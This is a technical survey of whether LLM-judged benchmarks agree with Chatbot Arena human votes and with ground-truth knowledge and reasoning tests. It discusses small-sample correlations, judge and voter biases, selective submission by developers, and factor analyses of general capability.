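IFEval's programs would pass a reply full of false statements, yet its scores can reach a correlation of 0.92 with human votes. A correlation of 0.91 for a judged benchmark is therefore poor evidence that the judge's verdicts capture what voters like about an answer. Models that are better in general may do better on both the benchmark and the human vote.

Much of the agreement comes from distinguishing strong models from weak ones. Among the 11 models that voters ranked highest, the correlations with human votes, calculated from Liu and colleagues' published scores, are only about 0.5 for Arena-Hard-Auto, 0.4 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.3 for IFEval. With so few models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

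Combining IFEval, which scores responses by rules, with a judge-scored benchmark can bring model rankings closer to human votes. When Liu and colleagues averaged each model's rank on IFEval with its rank on Arena-Hard-Auto, the correlation with the votes rose to 0.95. Averaging IFEval ranks with those from length-controlled AlpacaEval gave 0.93, barely better than IFEval alone.

### Agreement on models and agreement on answers

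A judge can rank models well while often disagreeing with people about single answers. Suppose voters prefer model A's answer to model B's on a fraction $p$ of prompts, and the judge matches the voters' verdict with probability $a$, whichever model they preferred. The judge's win rate for A is then

$$p' = ap + (1-a)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If voters prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them 65% of the time regardless of which model they prefer, the judge gives A a win rate of 53%. The judge still ranks the two models correctly, even though it disagrees with voters on about a third of the prompts. However, these disagreements shrink A's margin above 50% from ten points to three, which is too small to detect reliably with 500 prompts.

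The calculation assumes that the errors don't favour either model. If they do, a judge that usually agrees with people can get the ranking wrong. Suppose people prefer model A to model B on 52 of 100 prompts, and the judge disagrees with them on ten of those 52, each time choosing B's longer answer. The judge agrees with people on 90% of the prompts but gives A only 42 wins.

Gao and colleagues found that the judges most accurate on single pairs of answers aren't always the best at ranking models, even when both tests use the same answers and the same human verdicts. A developer therefore can't choose a leaderboard judge by its accuracy on single pairs alone.

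Chance-corrected agreement on single answers is often modest. In the 2026 audit, no judge's kappa on MT-Bench was above about 0.51. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 older judges with 20 collections of human judgments, most of which were not about chat answers. On tasks that required choosing a category, GPT-4o had the highest average kappa, 0.28.

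Results vary widely around that average, which includes questions about toxicity and medical safety that the judges often refused to answer. The researchers assigned a random label when a judge refused. GPT-4o did much better on two instruction-following datasets, with a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary pairs of answers and 0.58 on pairs designed to mislead a judge. The weaker Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.54 and 0.06.

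People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match their ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated this limit using items that several people had rated. On one collection, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.72, almost the same as the 0.74 between one person and the group. On a collection of chat dialogues, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.05 while people reached 0.58, so disagreement among people does not explain GPT-4o's low score.

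On tasks with graded ratings, all 11 judges matched non-experts more closely than experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and language models may both rely on surface features, though they call this speculative. If they're right, a judge could agree well with the Arena's voters and less well with specialists reading the same answers.

### Who votes, and on what

Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may respond to surface features and miss factual errors. Voters write their own prompts and don't have to know the subject. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, around 70% of votes are the first that a user casts in a session.

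Few of the prompts require specialist knowledge. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that only 5.5% qualified as expert-level when the site introduced that category in November 2025. About a third met the looser standard for hard prompts. Separate leaderboards now cover expert prompts and eight groups of occupations, but studies of judged benchmarks mostly use the overall ranking or the one for hard prompts.

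Human voters share some of the biases that researchers find in language-model judges. Style control exists because voters tend to prefer long answers. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary single-model chats into comparisons partway through. It found that votes in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

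If a judge and the voters share a bias, their agreement overstates the judge's quality. Bavaresco and colleagues give this as a reason to check the human ratings too. The bias toward long answers seems to be only partly shared. Correcting AlpacaEval for length in 2024 brought its results closer to the voters' preferences, probably because the judge had favored long answers even more than people did.

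### Selective submission

Developers can also influence the ranking by choosing which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* combined records of two million comparisons involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before releasing Llama 4.

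Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is usually a lucky one. After 3,000 votes against an evenly matched opponent, a rating has a standard error of about six points, so the highest rating among 50 equally good versions would be about 14 points too high on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the boost from luck at around 11 points for the same number of tests and votes, and says that it disappears as new votes arrive. The critics had suggested a boost of more than 100 points, but LMArena objected that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena has the stronger argument about the effect of luck alone.

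If the 27 versions differ in how much they flatter users or how warmly they write, picking the winner also selects for those traits, and the advantage remains as new votes come in. LMArena replied that helping developers find their best model is a good thing and that any substantial boost must come from a better model, which is true if "better" means more popular with voters.

The version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on the leaderboard in April 2025 beat GPT-4o, but Meta released a different version to the public. Willison (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version was not tuned for the leaderboard and ranked lower.

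The two sides also disagreed about who got the data. The critics estimated that Google's and OpenAI's models had each received about a fifth of all the prompts. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the comparisons, not the 8.8% it attributed to the critics. Most of that difference comes from how each side defined "open". *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public, or 38.6% in total.

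One widely repeated figure, a gain of up to 112% from training on Arena data, comes from an experiment on Arena-Hard, which is scored by a language-model judge. LMArena was right that the figure doesn't measure human votes. The experiment is evidence that developers can inflate a judged score with such data, but not that they can raise a model's ranking in human votes by the same amount.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the Arena showed them to users too rarely. The Arena is now a large business, with an annualised run rate of $100 million, more than ten million monthly users and over 82 million votes, according to Arena (2026).

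### The Arena's rules in 2026

The table compares the five recommendations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026).

| Recommendation in 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer sees the results for an unreleased model |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit except the site's capacity |
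| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | The site may remove models that are outdated, unavailable, or both worse and more expensive than others; it sets no shares |
| Show users the pairs that most reduce uncertainty | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List every model removed | The site keeps a public list |

Arena has dealt more thoroughly with lucky scores than with selection by developers. Since September 2025, it has marked a model's score as preliminary if the votes were cast before the model's release, and the label stays until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete. Arena also gives them conversations from these tests to help them improve their models, so they can keep learning what voters like.

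The Arena applies more filters to its votes than it did in 2024. In July 2025 it strengthened its limits on repeats of the most common prompts, which remove around 10% of votes, and its filter for conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. It also improved its method of giving less weight to models that appear often. Two months later it began excluding users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. A correlation with the Arena in 2026 therefore uses a somewhat different measure from the one AlpacaEval's developers used.

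Other organisations now collect votes too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting, because a slow answer might lose votes regardless of its quality. Agreement with several such leaderboards would support a judged benchmark more strongly than agreement with the Arena alone.

The Arena no longer relies only on votes. In June 2026 it added a ranking of agents based on what happens during real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model. One of these measures uses a language-model judge to determine whether a failed command was the agent's fault.

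### Forecasting the average vote

Arena launched its own automatic forecast of human votes, AutoEval, on 30 July 2026 (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). AutoEval has a new model answer recent prompts from the site, then uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to choose between the new answers and those already collected. The usual ranking formula combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models.

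To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released afterwards. Its ranking correlated with the live-vote ranking at more than 0.98. For pairs of models more than ten points apart, it picked the better one over 90% of the time. That accuracy is impressive, since a model with a ten-point lead wins only about 51.4% of votes, and it again depends on averaging over many prompts. On single votes, the reward model was 8–10% more accurate than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

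AutoEval is the strongest evidence so far that an automated judge can predict how the public will rank new models. It was trained on the Arena's votes and tested on the Arena's prompts, so general-purpose judges with fixed prompts should do worse, as the 2025 figures suggest. The leaderboard shows a new model's AutoEval score, clearly labelled, before the human votes are in. Validating a judged benchmark against that score would measure agreement between two language models rather than agreement with human voters.

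These forecasts are attractive in practice because they are cheap and fast. Li and colleagues estimate that running Arena-Hard-Auto costs about $20 per model, and AutoEval produces a ranking in under an hour, while live voting takes days. A developer can use either to drop the weakest of a dozen candidate models before paying for a proper test. Using them to choose between the last two is riskier, because most judged benchmarks agree least with voters on closely matched models.

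A benchmark that predicted the votes perfectly would still only show which model the Arena's users prefer on average, on the prompts they write. A hospital that wanted a model to summarise patients' notes would need to know how often the summaries were wrong, which most voters cannot check.

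## Correlation with knowledge and reasoning benchmarks

If judged scores reflect general capability, models with high judged scores should also do well on ground-truth tests of knowledge, reasoning and code. Reported correlations between the two kinds of score range from 0.40 to 0.93. Much of this variation comes from which models the researchers compared.

### Eight models on four leaderboards

The case for a weak link rests largely on a comparison by Feuer and colleagues. They correlated eight top-performing models' scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, Chatbot Arena and two collections of ground-truth tests, Stanford's HELM and LiveBench. LiveBench covers subjects from mathematics to data analysis and regularly replaces its questions. The table gives their Pearson correlations, with intervals calculated for this report because eight models is a very small sample.

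| Pair | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard-Auto | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

The usual interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models is

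$$\tanh\left(\text{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For LiveBench and Arena-Hard-Auto, artanh(0.51) is 0.563 and the margin is 0.877, which gives a range from −0.314 to 1.439. Applying tanh converts this to a correlation between −0.30 and 0.89, so the data are compatible with a strong correlation or none.

The differences between the correlations are somewhat more reliable than any single correlation, because all six come from the same eight models. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives p ≈ 0.02 for HELM agreeing more closely with LiveBench than with Arena-Hard-Auto, and p ≈ 0.07 for LiveBench agreeing more closely with HELM than with Arena-Hard-Auto. The two ground-truth collections probably resembled each other more than they resembled the judged benchmark, but it is unclear how weak their link to the judged benchmark was.

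*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) reported a very different correlation for the same pair of benchmarks. Across the models that had scores on both, LiveBench correlated at 0.88 with Arena-Hard-Auto and at 0.91 with Chatbot Arena. The most likely explanation for the difference is the choice of models, not a dispute between research groups, since three researchers, including Feuer, worked on both papers. LiveBench tested 40 models, including open models with half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and scores vary far more across that range than among eight leading models.

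The 0.88 correlation is the relevant one for judging whether a judged score can tell a weak model from a strong one. Choosing between leading models is closer to the situation behind the 0.51 correlation, where the score is much less informative.

### BenchBench

Researchers often validate a new benchmark by correlating it with an established one, but they have no agreed procedure for this. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) examined how much the results depend on arbitrary choices and built a software package, BenchBench, to standardise the comparison.

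One of their analyses correlates seven benchmarks with one another, using 20 randomly chosen models for each pair. Four score models against ground truth: MMLU, AGIEval (exam questions), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The other three use preferences, which come from language-model judges in AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench and from people in Chatbot Arena. Averaging the published Kendall correlations by group gives the following.

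| Benchmarks compared | Number of pairs | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth with ground truth | 6 | 0.79 |
| Preference with preference | 3 | 0.75 |
| Ground truth with preference | 12 | 0.67 |

Benchmarks agree more within each group than across groups, as in the eight-model comparison, but the gap is modest. A Kendall correlation of 0.67 means that two benchmarks rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 89% for a correlation of 0.79. Kendall correlations tend to be lower than Pearson correlations. By the conversion that Perlitz and colleagues fitted to their own data, a Kendall correlation of 0.67 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.79, well above the 0.40 and 0.51 in the eight-model comparison.

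AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, the only two judged benchmarks in the set, correlated with each other at just 0.57, while their average correlation with the four ground-truth benchmarks was 0.69. MT-Bench correlated more strongly with MMLU (0.75) than with AlpacaEval. The preference benchmarks group together because of Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes and correlated at 0.82 with AlpacaEval and 0.87 with MT-Bench. These data are therefore weak support for the idea that judged benchmarks form a group separate from tests of knowledge.

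Feuer and colleagues drew on BenchBench's public leaderboard for further evidence of separate groups. BenchBench measures how strongly a benchmark correlates with a reference, then compares that correlation with those of other benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks correlate with the reference at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A benchmark that correlates at 0.65 is half a standard deviation below average, so its z-score is −0.5. Any z-score above −1 counts as agreement with the reference.

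When the reference combined four ground-truth collections, the highest score on the leaderboard was 2.2, and the highest for a preference benchmark was 0.69. When it combined four preference benchmarks, the highest score was 1.8, and the highest for a ground-truth benchmark was 1.4. These scores show that benchmarks agree more closely within each group than across groups. But if they are z-scores of the kind just described, 0.69 is above average, and the best preference benchmark easily passes BenchBench's test of agreement with ground truth.

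Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models, chosen at random from the whole range of ability. They found that with small samples of models, the correlation between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. Choosing more models at random, combining several reference benchmarks and comparing each correlation with those of other benchmarks cut the standard deviation of their results from 0.31 to 0.10. The eight-model comparison used fewer than ten models and did not choose them at random from the whole range.

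They also warn that a low correlation may only mean that one of the benchmarks is noisy. A standard formula from psychological testing shows how much this can matter:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two benchmarks' reliabilities, meaning how well each would correlate with itself if repeated with new prompts. If both are 0.8 for some group of similar models, two benchmarks that measure exactly the same thing will correlate at only 0.8. Reliability depends on the group of models as well as the benchmark, and it is lowest when the models' scores are nearly equal. Perlitz and colleagues report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

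### Where single models come apart

A correlation describes a whole set of models, so it can be fairly high even when the benchmark's result for one of them is badly wrong. *FollowBench* (2023), which tests how many constraints a model can satisfy at once, compares its results with AlpacaEval and MMLU scores, and three of the models illustrate this problem.

| Model | AlpacaEval | MMLU | FollowBench |
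|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86.3 | 70.0 | 2.9 |
| WizardLM-13B | 89.2 | 52.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 92.7 | 63.0 | 2.1 |

WizardLM, a small open model, beat GPT-3.5 by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 17 points on MMLU and was clearly worse at following constraints. With 805 prompts, the AlpacaEval lead could be due to chance, but even a tie would be surprising for two models so far apart on the other tests. Llama 2 Chat's 6.4-point lead on AlpacaEval is too large to be due to chance. These win rates come from an early version of AlpacaEval, which used a weak baseline and did not correct for response length.

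Yet the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and MMLU is 0.71 across the six models in that comparison that have both scores. GPT-4 ranks first on both and the smallest Llama ranks last on both, which is enough to keep the correlation high. A developer who saw only this correlation might reasonably choose WizardLM over GPT-3.5 for a task that needs factual knowledge, but that would be the wrong choice.

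Such mismatches can have causes other than the judge. LiveBench uses programs to check answers to its instruction-following questions, which ask for tasks such as summarizing a news article within a word limit. To their surprise, White and colleagues found that scores in this category correlated relatively weakly with those in every other category across their 40 models. Among the 15 leading models, an experimental Gemini model from November 2024 had the best instruction-following score (80.1) and tied for the worst reasoning score (45.8). OpenAI's o1-mini had the best reasoning score (72.3) and one of the lowest instruction-following scores (65.4). If compliance is partly a separate skill, a judged benchmark that rewarded it properly would correlate less well with reasoning tests, even if the judge made no errors.

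### A worked example with 23 models

Liu and colleagues published scores for 23 models, which can be used to check how much the choice of models matters when the benchmarks stay the same. Their ground-truth measure is the hard version of MixEval, which matches real user questions with similar questions from existing tests. Most of the questions are multiple choice. For short written answers, a model compares the reply with the stored answer, which is much easier than judging quality.

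The correlations in this example are new calculations from the published scores, not results that the paper reports. Spearman's correlation for $n$ models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. (Ties require a small adjustment, which makes no difference to the two results worked out here.) For length-controlled AlpacaEval and MixEval, the squared differences add up to 978 across all 23 models, so the correlation is 1 − 5,868/12,144, or 0.52. That is a moderate link, with a rough 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.77.

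The table lists only the twelve models that human voters ranked highest, in the voters' order, with each model's rank among the twelve in brackets.

| Model | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MixEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.9 (3) | 63.3 (3) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 48.6 (5) | 51.7 (9) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 55.4 (2) | 62.2 (4.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.5 (8) | 65.5 (2) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39.2 (10) | 66.0 (1) |
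| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.6 (11) | 60.9 (6) |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.2 (4) | 47.6 (10) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.4 (9) | 54.8 (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 57.0 (1) | 47.4 (11) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47.7 (6) | 52.6 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35.6 (12) | 62.2 (4.5) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47.4 (7) | 47.0 (12) |

The squared rank differences add up to 389.5, so the rank correlation is 1 − 2,337/1,716, or −0.36. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, ranked first on one benchmark and eleventh on the other. Among the better models, those with higher AlpacaEval scores tended to score slightly lower on questions with known answers.

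The interval runs from −0.78 to 0.28, so the true correlation could easily be zero, and the result does not show that judges prefer less capable models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of a rank correlation as about 0.27 for 15 models when there is no real relation. For 12 models it is about 0.30. Much of the result also comes from three Llama models that did well on MixEval but took the bottom three places on AlpacaEval. Without them, the correlation is −0.17.

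A narrower spread of ability explains part of the drop from 0.52. The scores of the top twelve models span about 20 points on each benchmark, while those of the other eleven span about 30, and the correlation among those eleven is 0.53. But the top twelve still differ enough to be ranked, since human votes correlated with MixEval at 0.51 within this group. Among these twelve, AlpacaEval seems to no longer measure whatever the votes and MixEval both reflect.

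The same calculation for the other scores in the data shows how far this depends on the benchmark.

| Benchmark compared with MixEval | All 23 models | Top 12 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.52 | −0.36 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, raw | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, style-controlled | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 | 0.30 |
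| IFEval | 0.81 | 0.33 |

Every correlation is much lower among the top twelve models, and none of the correlations for that group is clearly different from zero. Across all 23 models, IFEval correlates with MixEval more strongly than the other benchmarks do, as it did with the human votes. Correcting for length lowered AlpacaEval's correlation with MixEval, while style control raised Arena-Hard-Auto's. These changes are too small to show whether such corrections generally make judged scores correlate better with capability.

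### Technical and conversational prompts

Arena-Hard-Auto, whose prompts are mostly technical, correlated more strongly with MixEval than AlpacaEval did, although both used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. This is expected, because a request to fix a program has a right answer even if the benchmark doesn't store it, so judging which reply is better often means judging which is correct. A birthday message can be judged on little except style. The two benchmarks also differ in their baselines and judge instructions, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

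*League of LLMs* (2025) found stronger correlations using only technical subjects. In its system, models evaluate one another without a fixed set of questions. Its mathematics ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with MATH-500 and 0.71 with AIME 2024, two sets of competition problems. Its programming ranking had correlations of 0.81 with HumanEval and 0.93 with LiveCodeBench, which test code written by models. All four correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, which requires at least about eight models for a correlation of 0.71. If the sample was near that minimum, even the 0.93 is an imprecise estimate.

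Kim, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *The BIGGEN BENCH*, kept the judge and the grading scale fixed and varied the ability under test. They wrote 765 prompts covering nine abilities, each prompt with its own rubric, and had GPT-4 Turbo grade the answers from 1 to 5. They correlated the grades of 61 chat models with the logarithm of each model's parameter count. Size is a crude stand-in for capability, but it can be measured without a judge.

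| Ability tested | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Multilingual tasks | 0.71 |
| Tool use | 0.55 |
| Reasoning | 0.53 |
| Safety | 0.36 |
| Instruction following | 0.34 |

Judged scores depended less on model size for instruction following than for reasoning, though the rough intervals overlap (0.10 to 0.54 for instruction following and 0.32 to 0.69 for reasoning). The prompts therefore seem to matter as well as the judge. Kim and colleagues similarly found that open and proprietary models differed least on safety and instruction following and much more on reasoning and multilingual tasks. If small open models can catch up more easily on instruction following than on reasoning, a benchmark full of ordinary requests will make them look closer to the leading models than they are.

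Some instruction-following tests are hard enough to depend on reasoning. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can break habits learned in training, for example by giving a deliberately wrong answer or writing advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. A language-model judge, tuned until it matched expert verdicts 98% of the time, scores the replies. OpenAI's reasoning models took the top three places among the 22 models in the English results. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 54.2, against 40.3 for the ordinary version, and the gap was wider for the 30-billion-parameter model (49.2 against 30.4).

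The advantage did not hold for all eight types of instruction. On the type that involves correcting the question, the larger reasoning model scored 5.9 and its ordinary counterpart scored 34.8. *Inverse IFEval* also ranks models differently from the original IFEval, so the measured relationship between instruction following and reasoning can depend on the benchmark.

### The judge's own ability

A judge's errors and biases can also make its ranking of models differ from one based on ground-truth answers. White and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4 Turbo did substantially better on Arena-Hard-Auto than on LiveBench, and attributed this to GPT-4's known bias towards its own answers. They also cite a case where GPT-4 marked a correct C++ program as wrong. In a preliminary experiment on logic puzzles and competition mathematics, they found signs that models have difficulty judging other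 models' answers to questions they have difficulty answering themselves, although they didn't consider the results definitive.

The data from the 23 models fit that account. Keeping Arena-Hard's prompts but replacing its default judge and instructions with GPT-4o and simpler instructions raised the correlation with MixEval from 0.71 to 0.77 for all the models and from 0.01 to 0.30 for the top twelve. Neither increase is large for samples of this size, and the simpler instructions may have contributed.

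Judges have become much better at spotting correct answers since then, which should bring judged scores on technical prompts closer to ground truth if the judges also give correctness enough weight. The newest evidence is indirect. *JudgeArena* (2026) used Gemma 4 31B to judge Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. On every benchmark except MT-Bench and a translated version of Arena-Hard, scores rose with each step up in size, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap.

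*JudgeArena* reasonably calls this a sanity check. The largest model was 34 times the size of the smallest and came from the same developer, so a benchmark that failed to separate them would be seriously flawed. A harder test would compare judged scores with results on agentic tasks, such as repairing real software, for a dozen or more leading models of similar ability from different companies. None of the studies above made this comparison, which is the one someone choosing among the models of late 2026 would need most.

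## Whether one general capability explains the correlations

Across a wide range of models, almost every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, even pairs as different as IFEval's word limits and MixEval's factual questions. The simplest explanation is that some models are better than others at everything. Charles Spearman suggested the same about people in 1904, after noticing that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Factor analysis, a statistical method that grew out of his work, estimates how much of the correlation between tests a single hidden dimension can explain.

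### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers rescale each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a percentage and a chess-style rating count equally. They then assume that a model's scores come from a few hidden factors plus whatever is particular to each benchmark:

$$z = Lf + e$$

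For a model tested on 12 benchmarks, $z$ is the list of its 12 rescaled scores, and $f$ is its level on each factor. $L$ is the table of loadings, which give the expected change in each score when a factor rises by one standard deviation. The remainder, $e$, contains noise and any ability that only one benchmark requires.

Nobody observes $f$ directly. Software looks for the loadings that come closest to reproducing the correlations between the benchmarks. With a single factor, the predicted correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $k$ is the product of their loadings:

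$$r_{jk} = \lambda_j \lambda_k$$

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) fitted one factor to the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. GPQA had a loading of 0.943 and IFBench 0.861, so the predicted correlation between them is 0.81. The factor explains 89% of the variance in GPQA scores (the squared loading), 74% in IFBench scores, and an average of 75% across the ten benchmarks.

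IFBench, which scores only compliance, follows the general factor more closely than Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions that has a loading of 0.768. This is some evidence that compliance improves along with other capabilities. The general factor doesn't explain the remaining 26% of IFBench's variance, which could be noise, a separate skill at compliance, or both.

A general factor reflects only the kinds of test used to derive it. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models a visual puzzle from human intelligence testing, in which the model picks the missing figure in a grid. The models' puzzle scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks, but with so few models the 95% interval is wide, from −0.57 to 0.68.

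### How many factors to keep

Adding factors always improves the fit, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. The usual rules rely on a factor's eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for when each benchmark contributes one unit. In parallel analysis, researchers generate many tables of random numbers the same size as the table of benchmark scores and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the random tables usually produce. The looser Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

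*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 tasks, using the Kaiser rule and a target of 85% of the variance explained. Parallel analysis of the 156 models had supported only one. The number of factors found depends on the number of tests as well as the rule, because the Kaiser cutoff, an eigenvalue of 1, is 2.3% of the variance in 44 tasks but 10% in ten benchmarks. A minor ability can therefore count as a factor in a long list of tests but not in a short one.

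### Model size as a common cause

The first studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. As Kearns recounts, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three across 29 models, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension was the largest, and it correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and tried to group the tests according to a theory of human abilities. The theory did not fit, and they settled on a solution with one general factor that accounted for about two-thirds of the variance.

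Kearns suspected that this general factor was mostly model size. He compared the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between two sets was 0.64. He then fitted S-shaped curves to predict the scores from model size, and the average correlation between the parts of the scores that the curves left unexplained was 0.48.

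The same study extracted five factors from the original scores. The largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared, and model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor. Kearns concludes that the general factor is an illusion created by scale. That conclusion is stronger than the results support, because size leaves more than half of the variation in the factor unexplained, and an average correlation of 0.48 is still substantial. Better training data and methods can also improve many abilities at once without making a model larger.

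When Kearns put the scores on a scale that stretches differences near the top and bottom, the largest factor's share of the common variance fell to 41%. He then added model size to the analysis, and the share stayed at 41%, so the drop seems to come from the change of scale rather than the correction for size.

All 19 tests in this study were reasoning puzzles in the same format, so the results are not direct evidence about instruction following or scores given by language-model judges. The shared format may also account for some of the correlation that remained.

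### Release date as a common cause

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so researchers have used release dates instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code. A single dimension explained 90% of the variance. After Krakauer subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark's scores, a single dimension explained 77%, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

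Looking at shorter periods also narrows the range of models. On four of those benchmarks, the first dimension explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models had begun to specialise, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this.

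He also reports that most pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively once he removes the general dimension, with an average correlation of −0.24, and reads this as specialisation hidden beneath general ability. But the five tests load almost equally on that dimension, so removing it leaves each model with five residuals that add up to about zero. A high residual on one test must be offset by lower ones on the others, which forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4. The negative average is therefore an effect of the arithmetic, though the correlations between individual pairs may still be informative.

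Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied release dates with a larger sample than Krakauer's, taken from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The sample covers 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

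One factor again dominated. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, and the second was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data could produce. Before collecting the data, Zhu had chosen parallel analysis to decide how many factors to retain, and it retained one. A single factor would carry all the common variance by definition, so Zhu extracted three to measure how dominant the first was. The first factor carried 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on it ($R^2$ = 0.505).

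Adjusting every benchmark for release date reduced the first factor's share by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%. Zhu had set 15 points in advance as the threshold for a large date effect. The narrow miss means little, because Zhu had based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns's results and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points. With one row per model instead of several, the drop was 24.1 points. Parallel analysis still retained one factor after the adjustment.

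Newer models are better, so adjusting for release date removes real progress along with anything else that changes over time. Whether to adjust depends on the comparison. Someone deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model wants to know about that progress, while someone choosing between two models released in the same month needs to know what the benchmarks measure apart from it.

### Where instruction following and judged scores fit

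Zhu used the three-factor solution to look for finer structure in the date-adjusted scores. The table shows the loadings for six of the benchmarks. This analysis is exploratory because the pre-set rule had retained only one factor.

| Benchmark | Scoring | Agentic work | Academic knowledge | Physics and hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (professional tasks) | pairwise judgements | 0.84 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
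| Terminal-Bench v2.1 (computer tasks) | share completed | 1.01 | −0.12 | 0.03 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | correct answers | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| IFBench (constraints) | rule checks | −0.13 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | correct answers | 0.34 | 0.67 | −0.12 |
| CritPt (physics research) | correct answers | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

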